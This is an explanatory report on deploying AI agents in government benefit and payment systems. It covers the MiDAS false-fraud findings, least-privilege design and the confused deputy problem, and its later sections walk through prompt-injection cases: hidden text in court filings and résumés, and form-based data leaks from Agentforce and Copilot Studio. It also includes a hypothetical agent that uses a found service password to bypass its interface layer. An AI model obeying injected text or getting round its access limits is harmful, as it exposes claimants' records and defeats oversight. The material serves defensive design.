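The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS issued findings without human review. It used logic trees, which are sequences of fixed questions with a set outcome for each answer. According to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software found fraud if, for example, a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. Claimants may fail to return a questionnaire because they are hiding income, have moved house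 or did not understand the letter, but the logic tree treated all of these cases as fraud.

Northern Express describes a claimant called Martin who worked part-time while receiving benefits. The agency asked for her pay for each week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each paycheck per week. If she had earned $300 one week and $100 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for each week, which adds up to the same total. Her employer reported her actual weekly earnings, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

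In Martin's case the claimant had done the averaging, but the agency also did it. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread each quarter's wages over its weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* calls this practice "income spreading". The agency later discovered that some people had not earned the money in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Robodebt involved the same error, but with income averaged over a year instead of a quarter.

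Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they come from different reviews.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, 2017: decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: flagged by computer, then handled by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a review of only about 42% of the flagged cases. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The later figures, from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover all the fraud penalties from the period that people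 had not appealed, so the 85% is a better estimate for decisions by computer alone. Across both groups in the full review, the agency overturned about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%.

The Talent Investment Agency concluded that in most of the overturned fraud cases, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly attributed it to fraud. Wage records can show that two amounts differ, but not what a person intended, however carefully they are read.

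The lower error rate for cases that staff handled suggests that people caught some of the mistakes, although those cases may also have been different from the start. But 44% is still a very high error rate for fraud accusations, so it isn't safe to assume that human review will correct the software's mistakes.

MiDAS was a modern replacement, but it had to work with old records, including cases from as far back as 2007. In a September 2014 report quoted by Government Technology, CSG, a contractor on the project, said that older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because of "converted data". Conversion can preserve a number but lose the context needed to interpret it, as with the weekly and monthly pensions. CSG was describing the workload, so its report does not show how many false findings came from converted data.

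As in Australia, someone had objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency turned off automated findings in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, an official at the US Department of Labor told the agency that every finding of fraud needed a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make the decision. Taken literally, this guidance would also bar an AI agent from making the decision.

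Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million after the reviews. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the class at about 3,000 people, which gives an average of roughly $6,700 each before any deductions. The Associated Press (2017) had reported that the system wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, so most of them were not part of this settlement.

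An agent might have handled Martin's case better by adding up both sets of figures over two weeks, finding that they matched and asking her how she had worked out her weekly pay. Whether it did so would depend partly on its tools. If the only tool for closing a case offers just "fraud" and "no fraud", an agent that cannot tell which applies has to guess or leave the case open, and its instructions may discourage leaving cases open.

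### What changes when an agent interprets the data

Unlike a fixed rule, which uses only the information its programmer anticipated, an agent can use information that nobody told it to look for. In the Robodebt example, it could notice that the person's benefit claim began in the same fortnight that their declared pay stopped, conclude that the annual figure came from the earlier job, and ask for payslips. This is much closer to what the compliance officers used to do than to what Robodebt did, and it is a real argument for using agents.

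But the ability that lets an agent interpret irregular data also lets it find a plausible reading that is wrong. If a pension record lists an amount of 20.00 with no unit, a well-written conventional program that needed the unit would stop with an error. The pension agent may instead infer from the surrounding records that the amount is weekly, write a reasonable explanation in the case notes and continue. If the inference is wrong, the explanation makes the mistake harder to spot, because a colleague who reads it may not realize that the unit was missing.

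An agent built on a language model may also give different answers to the same input, so two pensioners with identical records could receive different awards, and a second attempt at the same case could reverse the first. A fixed rule makes the same mistake each time, so investigators can more easily find the people it harmed. The Robodebt settlement can sort people by whether averaging produced all or part of their debt because averaging was a defined calculation. If an agent had interpreted income differently from case to case, the government would have had to find out which interpretation the agent used for each person. Without a record of that, the government would have had to reopen every case before it could correct any.

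Small error rates add up. Suppose a decision depends on five fields and an agent reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads all five correctly about 95% of the time. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 notices a week, about 980 people a week would receive a notice based on at least one misread field. That would still be a great improvement on MiDAS, and some of the errors would not change the result. But the errors would be scattered among correct decisions and could not be traced to a single faulty line of code.

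These figures are only illustrative because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. Even a high score on a tidy database with a description of each field would be weak evidence of how well an agent would perform on a database without descriptions.

Agencies could produce better evidence from their own past mistakes. Michigan, for example, has 62,784 fraud cases that reviewers have examined a second time. An agency with a collection like this could give an agent the information that was available at the time of the original decision, and compare its conclusions with the reviewers'. The reviewers will have made some mistakes of their own, but the test would use real records, with all their gaps. Three details would matter:

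- The agent should process each case several times. If it is right nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, it will get a given case right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. A single run per case would hide this.
- The test should count how often the agent stops when information is missing. An agent that guesses correctly in 80 cases out of 100 and one that answers 80 correctly and refers the other 20 to a person have the same number of correct answers, but the first has made 20 wrong decisions.
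- The sample must be large enough. An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases could still have an error rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At 20,000 cases a week, that is 200 errors. Even a much larger random sample might miss a case as rare as the two DVLs, so testers would have to add unusual cases deliberately.

An agency cannot expect to excuse an error by saying that AI agents are unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, an agency that knows an agent may misread a record has to limit what the agent can do based on that misreading. The paper cites Robodebt as a case of automated decisions causing harm without adequate legal control.

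The Royal Commission advised the welfare agency to document which people a compliance process should exclude and to put those exclusions in the technical specifications. It also recommended documenting the assumptions and data sources behind such measures and every step in a data-matching program. For the pension database, a similar first step would be a dictionary that gives the unit, period and source of each field, with the date of any change. If a field has no entry, the agency could let the agent read the field but not use it to change an award. The work is slow and depends on experienced staff who may be about to retire.

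The commission also recommended that agencies that automate decisions make their business rules and algorithms available for independent scrutiny. An agency can easily do this for a formula such as averaging, but an AI agent may work out its interpretation only when it opens the case, so there is no rule to publish in advance. The agency can reduce this problem by dividing the work. In the Robodebt example, the agent would collect payslips and extract the amount and date of each payment, and a conventional program would apply the legal formula to the actual fortnights. If the payslips did not account for the whole A$26,000, the program would not calculate a debt. The agent could still misread a payslip, but an official could check each figure against the original, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

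## What the agent is permitted to do

Having a conventional program calculate a debt is safe only if the agent that collects the payslips cannot change the debt. Telling the agent not to change it is a weak safeguard, because a model may misread or fail to follow an instruction. Giving the agent a login that doesn't allow the change is a stronger one.

Computer systems control access in two steps. Authentication establishes who is asking, usually from a password, key or certificate. Authorisation decides what that user may do. For example, when a pension clerk logs in with her password, the system may let her change an address but not approve a £5,000 back payment. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. An agent that handles changes of address needs to edit the addresses in the cases it is working on, and very little else.

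Agents complicate both steps because one request may involve several parties. For example, a pensioner writes a letter asking for a change, a clerk passes it to the agent, the agent calls a tool, and the tool logs in to the old system. The old system authenticates only the tool's login. It receives no information about who wrote the letter or whether that person was entitled to the change.

### Why least privilege is hard on an old system

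Many old systems have only a few broad access roles. A pension system might have one for viewing records, one for editing them and one for approving large payments. The editing role covers every record and almost every field. That breadth was tolerable when only trained clerks had the role, because a clerk makes perhaps a few dozen changes a day and works near a supervisor. An agent with the same role can work much faster and has no supervisor nearby. Adding a narrower role may mean changing every program that checks roles.

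Software usually logs in through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a named person. Over the years, an agency may connect a nightly file transfer, a reporting tool and a call-centre system to the same service account. The account then needs every permission that any of them needs, and an agent that uses the account gets all of them. The old system's log shows the same account name for every change made through it, so an investigator can't easily tell the agent's changes from the file transfer's.

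The passwords of such accounts tend to stay the same for years, because programmers have copied them into scripts, nobody has a complete list of the copies, and changing a password could stop an overnight job. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. If an agency changes a password once a year, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for six months on average, compared with at most 15 minutes for a credential that expires after 15 minutes.

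Some old systems also check permissions only at login. A clerk logs out at the end of the day, but an agent's session might run for weeks. If the agency withdraws a permission during that time, the agent may keep using it until the session ends. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical customer support agent that similarly relies on stored permission decisions. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent can still call account functions that should require a fresh check each time.

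### The write access error at the US Treasury

The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which pays most of the federal government's bills, disbursed nearly 1.3 billion payments worth more than $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025. Early that year, it gave access to several payment systems to an employee on the Treasury's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team, which was reviewing how payments worked. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows how a permission error can arise despite formal approvals and close monitoring.

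Joseph Gioeli, a deputy commissioner of the bureau, stated in a sworn declaration (*Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, 2025) that the bureau planned to give the employee read-only access. The employee had to use a bureau laptop that logged his activity and blocked USB drives and cloud storage. But an administrator gave him read and write access to one database in the system that agencies use to create and certify payments. He could then have changed payment data, such as the amounts.

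GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) traces the mistake to the request ticket. The requested access changed between "read-only" and "read/write" several times in the ticket's comments, and the last comment before approval specified "read/write". GAO criticises the bureau for having no process to verify that the access granted matched the access approved. Such a check might have missed this error, though, because the administrator granted the access specified in the ticket's last entry. The ticket also needed a single access-level field that the approver had to confirm.

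The sources disagree about the dates:

- GAO and the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) date the error to 31 January 2025 and the correction to 1 February. The employee first entered the database on 5 February, so by this account he never had a chance to use the write access.
- Gioeli's declaration puts the write access in place on 5 February, during a session that database administrators supervised, and its discovery on the following morning.

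GAO's dates are probably right because they come from the account's logs, whereas Gioeli made his declaration within days of the events, before the bureau had finished its forensic review. None of the three sources reports any change to the data. Gioeli believed the employee never knew he could write to the database. GAO calls its findings on access preliminary because its wider review is still under way.

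An agent with permission to change payment records might do so if a task seemed to require it, and the database would accept the change. An agent can also start work within seconds of being connected, so correcting its permissions the next day could be too late.

Read-only access has its own risks. Gioeli notes that a complex query could overburden the payment system. GAO also found that the same employee had, without approval, emailed two staff members at another agency an unencrypted file of more than 350 people's names and payment amounts. The file had reached him through colleagues, and the bureau had not set its data protection tool to catch such an email. An agent that can read records and send email can disclose those records, so an agency has to consider an agent's tools together.

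Bureau officials gave the employee access to the payment systems before he had signed the security rules, because they assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had signed them. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that the bureau had no written procedure for changing users' access to its main payment database, which handles about 88% of federal payments. An official said that staff generally understood the procedure. The bureau has since moved the database off the mainframe and says it has adopted a written procedure for all its databases.

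A second member of the DOGE team had no login and watched while staff opened systems for him. GAO reports that the bureau cannot list everything he saw, because this kind of access leaves no log entries linked to the person watching. A similar gap arises when people work through an agent that uses a shared service account, because the log records the account but not the person who made the request.

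### The confused deputy

A program can have the right permissions and still use them on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it a "nearly true story" because he had changed some inessential details.

The program was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare wanted it to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the company gave it permission to write files in its own directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, which helps them find mistakes in their code. Tymshare's billing file was in the compiler's directory, and one customer named that file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there,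 and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler acted with authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

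Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who had no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler could not write to it on that customer's behalf.

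An agent at a pension office is in much the same position as the compiler. Its service account can edit every record, while the pensioner who writes to it is entitled to change only her own. Suppose she sends her new address, says that her sister is moving in with her, and includes the sister's account number. The agent may update both records, although the sister has not asked for a change and may not be moving. This can happen without any bad intent. An attacker might use prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction although its source has no authority to give one.

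Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, so a patient reviewer could have found each place where it wrote a file. An agent decides what to do based on the wording of a letter, and no reviewer can check every letter in advance. This is a strong reason to enforce the limit outside the model, where the same rule applies however the agent interprets the letter.

### A hypothetical case in procurement

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example of how a confused deputy could arise with agents. An organisation has an agent manage purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.

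A malicious actor then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the audit log, which records who did what and under what authority, shows a trusted agent doing the kind of work it was set up to do.

The log is accurate in that the agent did approve the payments. It would be more useful if each entry also recorded who made the request and which contract or invoice it concerned. An investigator could then look for approvals with no genuine request behind them. This would help only after the payments were approved, and only if the attacker could not also supply a convincing request.

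The scenario is an illustration and gives no evidence of how often such attacks occur or succeed. Its most useful detail is that the compromised tool was low-risk. An agency that assesses each tool separately would probably pay little attention to a scheduling or formatting tool, even if that tool could influence an agent that approves payments. A tool's risk depends partly on the permissions of the agent that uses it.

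### Ways to narrow an agent's permissions

The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and keeping a register of approved agents. The agency should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register. When each agent has a separate identity, the agency can switch off a faulty one without stopping the nightly file transfer, and can see in the log which agent made each change.

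Credentials should expire when the job is finished. The guidance also recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. An agent that could extend its own access could bypass all the other limits.

Another remedy is to tie permission to the citizen's case, much as Hardy's capability tied it to a file. When a clerk opens a pensioner's case for the agent, the agency's software issues a digital token that covers only a few named fields in that account and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. If the agent tries to update the sister's record, the request fails because the token does not cover it.

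Separating reading from writing limits the damage from a misread document. The joint guidance suggests distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the pension office, one agent could read letters and propose changes in a fixed format, and a second program could make the changes without seeing the letters. The separation achieves little unless the second program checks each proposal against its own rules.

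The US Treasury has long divided payment work between officials in a similar way. One official enters a group of payments, and another examines and certifies them before they go out. Giving both roles to agents built on the same model would weaken this check because, as with the NATS backup, both could make the same mistake.

An agency can also limit the size and number of changes an agent makes. In the earlier Pension Credit example, where an agent misread £20 a month as £20 a week, a limit of £10 a week on any change would let the correct reduction of about £4.60 through and send the mistaken one to a clerk. The limit would miss smaller errors, such as misreading £8 a month as £8 a week, which would reduce the award by about £6 a week too much. A daily limit on the number of changes would limit the harm from a repeated mistake. If the agent could make only 50 changes a day, each of up to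 £10 a week, one day's mistakes could reduce claimants' awards by at most £500 a week in total.

These limits need to be checked on every request, and the joint guidance recommends a central service that approves or refuses each one. For a change of address, the service would check the agent's identity, the open case, the requested field and the number of changes so far that day. If the clerk had closed the case a minute earlier, the service would refuse the request even though the agent was still logged in.

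### Two million records or one open case

Suppose a pension office has 2 million records with 40 fields each, and uses an agent to handle 400 change-of-address letters a day. The office could let the agent edit any record, or restrict it to the address and its start date in whichever case a clerk has opened.

| | Can edit any record | Can edit the open case |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach at one time | 2 million | 1 |
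| Fields within reach at one time | 80 million | 2 |
| Effect of using another person's account number in 1% of cases | 4 wrong records changed a day | 4 requests refused a day |
| Effect of a fault that repeats ten changes a second | Every record changed in about 56 hours | Only cases that clerks open, at most 400 a day |
| Can change bank details | Yes | No |

If the fault began at 6 p.m. on Friday, the first agent could alter every record before the office opened at 8 a.m. on Monday. The second agent could act over the weekend only if someone opened cases for it.

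The narrow permission doesn't make the agent more accurate. The agent can still enter 8 Station Road instead of 3 Station Road in the correct case, and the pensioner's letters will go to a neighbour. The case must also be chosen by the clerk or determined by the pensioner's own login. If the agent can open any case itself, it can work through all 2 million one at a time, and the narrow permission will only make it slower than the broad one would.

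Narrow permissions create extra work for clerks. When a couple moves house, the agent can update only the record of the partner whose case is open, so a clerk has to open the other partner's case. If this happens often, managers will be tempted to widen the agent's access. A token covering both partners' cases would be safer, because the agent still couldn't access the other 1,999,998 records.

### NIST's work on agent identity

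The main American effort to develop guidance on these questions is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

The paper identifies several standards that might help. OAuth issues tokens that give a program specific rights, and MCP already uses it. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM helps organisations create and withdraw identities across many systems. Next Generation Access Control can base access decisions on attributes of the user and the record, such as whether a case is open.

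Booth and colleagues also ask how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it cannot fully predict at deployment. This is hard for a general office assistant, which may need access to the calendar today and a contract tomorrow. It is easier for many public services, where an agency can define the task narrowly. An agent that changes addresses does not need to edit bank details, even if its reasoning is unpredictable. It becomes hard again if the agency asks one agent to "resolve the case", since that might require almost any action.

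Other questions in the paper are how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to link that action to the person who authorised it. The initial project would cover agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not provide guidance on how a pension office can recognise a citizen's own AI assistant.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors. In a post based on the comments, NIST observes that many of the risky practices have troubled identity management for decades. The Tech Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses from companies and other organisations to a separate NIST request about securing agents. It finds a consensus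 that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

This project has no finished guide yet for agencies that want to connect an agent now. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, still lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".) NIST has separately proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. Agencies can already use the underlying standards, but they must work out how to combine them on their own.

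### What an interface layer can enforce

A mainframe program from the 1970s can't read an OAuth token or check whether a clerk has a case open, but an interface layer can do both. The agent presents its own short-lived credential to the layer, which checks the case, the field and the daily limits. If the request passes, the layer logs in to the old system with the service account and makes the change. The old system still has a single broad role, but the agent never receives the password for it.

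The layer can also add checks that the old system lacks. For example, the US Treasury's main payment system did not reject clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine nines. The Treasury Office of Inspector General reported that a search covering two months found more than 560,000 payments with such numbers, worth about $23 billion. The payments were not necessarily wrong, but without valid numbers the Treasury could not check whether the recipients owed the government money. The auditors recommended rejecting such payments and requiring agencies to notify the Treasury when they needed to use an invalid number. A new check in an interface layer would need a similar procedure for exceptions, or it could block legitimate payments.

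These controls fail if the agent can bypass the layer. Suppose the pension agent can also run commands on a server where an old script contains the service account's password. The agent could use it to log in to the database directly and reach every field in all 2 million records, with no daily limit. The old system's log would show its changes under the usual service account, as though they had come through the layer. An agent could do this without hostile intent, since it might find the password while looking for a way around an error message.

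To prevent this, the agency has to close the other routes. It should give the layer a new service account that no old script uses, and let that account log in only from the layer's own servers. It should keep the agent off any machine that holds older passwords, and block the agent's access to the clerks' screens and the batch queue. Each night, the agency can compare the number of changes the old system made under the new account with the number the layer approved. If the old system shows 412 changes and the layer approved 400, someone needs to explain the other 12.

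The layer also has broad access to the old system, so it too can become a confused deputy. If a programming error makes it check one account number and then send another to the old system, an agent with a token for one case could change any record. But the layer is conventional software with fixed rules, which programmers can review and test far more thoroughly than an agent's interpretation of a letter. The agency also needs a plan for when the layer breaks down. If 400 letters are waiting and a manager gives the agent the database password for the afternoon, the agent gets the broad access that the layer was meant to prevent, and may keep that access long after the layer is working again.

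## Instructions hidden in what the public submits

Within the limits set by its permissions, an agent's actions depend on the text it reads, and at a public agency outsiders write much of that text. A pensioner's letter is supposed to give the agent facts, such as a new address. If the letter also contains an instruction to the agent, the agent may follow it as though the office had written it. This is called prompt injection, and it can happen even when every login is valid and every permission is set correctly.

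### How a letter becomes an instruction

When the pension office's agent starts work on a letter, the software around the model combines the office's instructions, the tool descriptions and the letter, in that order, into one long text. If the agent looks up the pensioner's record, the software adds it to the end. The software converts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts the next token.

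Only the staff's instructions carry authority, but the model receives them and the letter in the same stream of text. Suppliers train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions. This makes injection less likely to work, but the model still predicts its next step from text that includes the letter. The sender needs no login or direct contact with the agent. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's guide for businesses, call this indirect route the more dangerous one because it can reach systems that the attacker never touches.

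SQL injection is an older, similar problem. SQL is a language for sending commands to a database. If a web form asks for a surname and a carelessly written program pastes the answer into an SQL command, someone can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Attackers have used this method to copy or alter whole databases through one box on a web page.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a surname and never as part of the command, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type.

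David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He warns security staff that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. Those queries work because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy that programmers cannot fully repair because it is "inherently confusable". If a service cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

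According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that language models will follow the same pattern, but without a complete remedy.

Most letters to a pension office contain a request, which adds a further complication. A pensioner who asks the office to change her address from 1 June is telling it to do something, and the agent's job is to record what she is asking for and then follow the office's own procedure. A model that disregarded every request in a letter would be no use for this work, so it is harder to separate material from instructions here than in, say, a tool that summarises news articles.

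### Why agencies are exposed

A pension office has to consider a claim from anyone who may be entitled to a pension, including someone who has tried to cheat it before. Unlike a company, it cannot respond to hostile messages by closing its web form or blocking the sender. It must accept forms, appeals, photographs of documents and medical letters, often from people with money at stake. Some of these documents come from employers, landlords or doctors, so a claimant may pass on a file without knowing everything in it.

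A case in Connecticut shows how far this duty extends. In the summer of 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions for AI systems in several court filings. According to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), the judge ordered the plaintiff to file all documents on paper and in person. The plaintiff could still use the court. Printing removes text that only software can read, but an instruction in ordinary print would survive printing and scanning. A pension office also could not reasonably require every claimant to file in person.

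Instructions can be hidden in many parts of a submission. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, lists the body of a petition, its attachments, file properties, comments, and images that software converts to text. It also lists the reference collections that an AI tool searches for background. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add web searches and the results that tools return. For example, an agent that looks up an employer's website to check a payslip is also reading text from another outsider.

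An old system can also hide where a piece of text came from. In a benefits database, for example, staff may have spent twenty years typing their own remarks and pasting extracts from claimants' letters into the same free-text notes field. A clerk can usually tell the two apart by style, but an agent receives the whole field as a single piece of text, with nothing to show which parts an outsider wrote. The letter containing those parts may have arrived months earlier, through a channel unconnected to the agent.

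Prompt injection is likely a growing threat to US state and local governments, partly because they have adopted generative AI so widely, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026). Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% of whom reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The question covered all generative AI, so the figure does not measure how many of these governments let an agent read what the public submits.

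### Web forms that influenced an agent

Security researchers have shown that text in a web form can redirect a commercial agent. The first of the three cases below concerns Agentforce, the Salesforce product that the IRS began introducing in November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the security company Noma found a flaw in it, known as ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September 2025, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, so the repair came before the IRS rollout. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the other two cases.

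| Product | Entry point | Agent's access | Possible consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce (2025) | Public form for sales enquiries | Customer records | Records sent to an outside web address | Salesforce limited output to trusted addresses and secured an expired web domain |
| Agentforce (2026) | Public form for sales enquiries | Records of sales enquiries | Records sent out by email | Salesforce issued a patch |
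| Microsoft Copilot Studio (2026) | Form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product | Customer data and connected actions | Customer data sent to an outside email address | Microsoft issued a patch |

These reports describe what researchers showed to be possible, and none describes an actual theft. They matter to public agencies because a benefits claim form works much like a sales enquiry form. Anyone can fill it in, the text goes into a record, and an agent may later read that record.

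The two Agentforce cases also show the limits of such repairs. In 2025 Salesforce stopped the agent from sending data to untrusted web addresses. The flaw disclosed in 2026 let data out by email instead. Each repair was worth making, but closing one way out of the system did not stop the model from treating form text as an instruction.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the public vulnerability record for the Copilot Studio flaw, classes it as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in a command. The category suits older flaws, in which a programmer can list the characters with special meanings, but a hostile sentence in plain English has no such characters. Mismatches like this led David C to warn against the comparison with SQL.

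### Attempts that courts have confirmed

Public bodies have confirmed attempts at prompt injection, and the clearest accounts come from courts. AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Brazilian labour court that developed Galileu, an AI tool that other labour courts also use. In a case decided in Parauapebas on 12 May 2026, Galileu detected hidden text addressed to it in a petition. It kept the text out of its processing and alerted the user, and the judge examined the passage himself before acting.

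He fined the two lawyers responsible R$84,000 (about $16,500), a tenth of the value of the case, according to Bush and Gray. He also referred the matter to the bar association. In his view, the lawyers had breached their duty by inserting the text, whether or not it worked. A second Brazilian case followed in Bahia. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records that Galileu again detected the attempt and the court sanctioned the lawyer.

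404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working at the Connecticut court found the hidden text, and that the court does not use AI to process documents, so there was no system for the text to influence. The plaintiff had hidden such text more than once, according to the findings in EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026).

No public body in these accounts confirms that an injection succeeded. This is only mildly reassuring, because courts can report only the attempts they notice. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça points out that a summary can look impartial and still reflect a hidden instruction in a petition. Judges who read Galileu's summaries may therefore have had no reason to suspect any hidden instructions it missed. Those judges can still read the original petition, whereas no one reviews the original request when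 an agent changes an address on its own.

### How often an attempt might succeed

To estimate its risk, an agency needs to know how many hostile submissions it receives and how often they work. The best figure for how common they are comes from job applications. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) describes research by Duke University and its partners on about 200,000 résumés from a hiring platform. At least 1% contained concealed text meant to mislead the AI system that screened them. Bush and Gray add that more than 90% of the concealed passages supplied false facts, such as invented skills, rather than instructions to the system. That leaves fewer than about 200 résumés with hidden instructions, or roughly one in 1,000.

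Benefit claimants may behave differently from job applicants, and the study counted only concealed text. But at a rate of one in 1,000, the pension office that receives 400 letters a day would get about 100 hostile letters in a year of 250 working days.

Repeated attempts can make a success likely even when each attempt will probably fail. If an office receives 50 hostile submissions, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions.

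| Chance of success per submission | At least one success in 50 | At least one success in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% | More than 99.9% |

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another, but real attempts may not be. In an extreme case, one person sends the same text 50 times, and there is a 2% chance that this text works on the model. The chance of at least one success is then 2%, but if the text works, it works all 50 times. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but when the attempts are identical, the agency faces a small chance of a large incident instead of a likely small one.

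The 64% figure is too low if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first. The agency can lower the attacker's chances by noticing the early failures and changing its defences. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. Agencies that use the same model also share the risk, since text that works at one may well work at the others.

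The same arithmetic makes suppliers' test results hard to compare. An attack success rate of 2% for one attempt becomes 18% for ten independent attempts and 87% for 100. Two suppliers with equally vulnerable models could therefore publish 2% and 87% if one counted single attempts and the other allowed 100 tries at each task. A rate also applies only to the model, tools and type of input tested. A result for an agent that browses the web is weak evidence about one that reads scanned letters and edits pension records. An agency needs to know the model version, setting and number of attempts behind any figure, and to repeat the test with its own forms and tools.

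### Filters and the people they stop

A filter examines a submission before the agent reads it. The simplest filters look for known phrases, but David C is wary of them because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. More elaborate ones use another model to check whether a passage is addressed to an AI system. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have got past many filters that did well in tests with a fixed set of attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filters, but describe input controls in general as a partial remedy.

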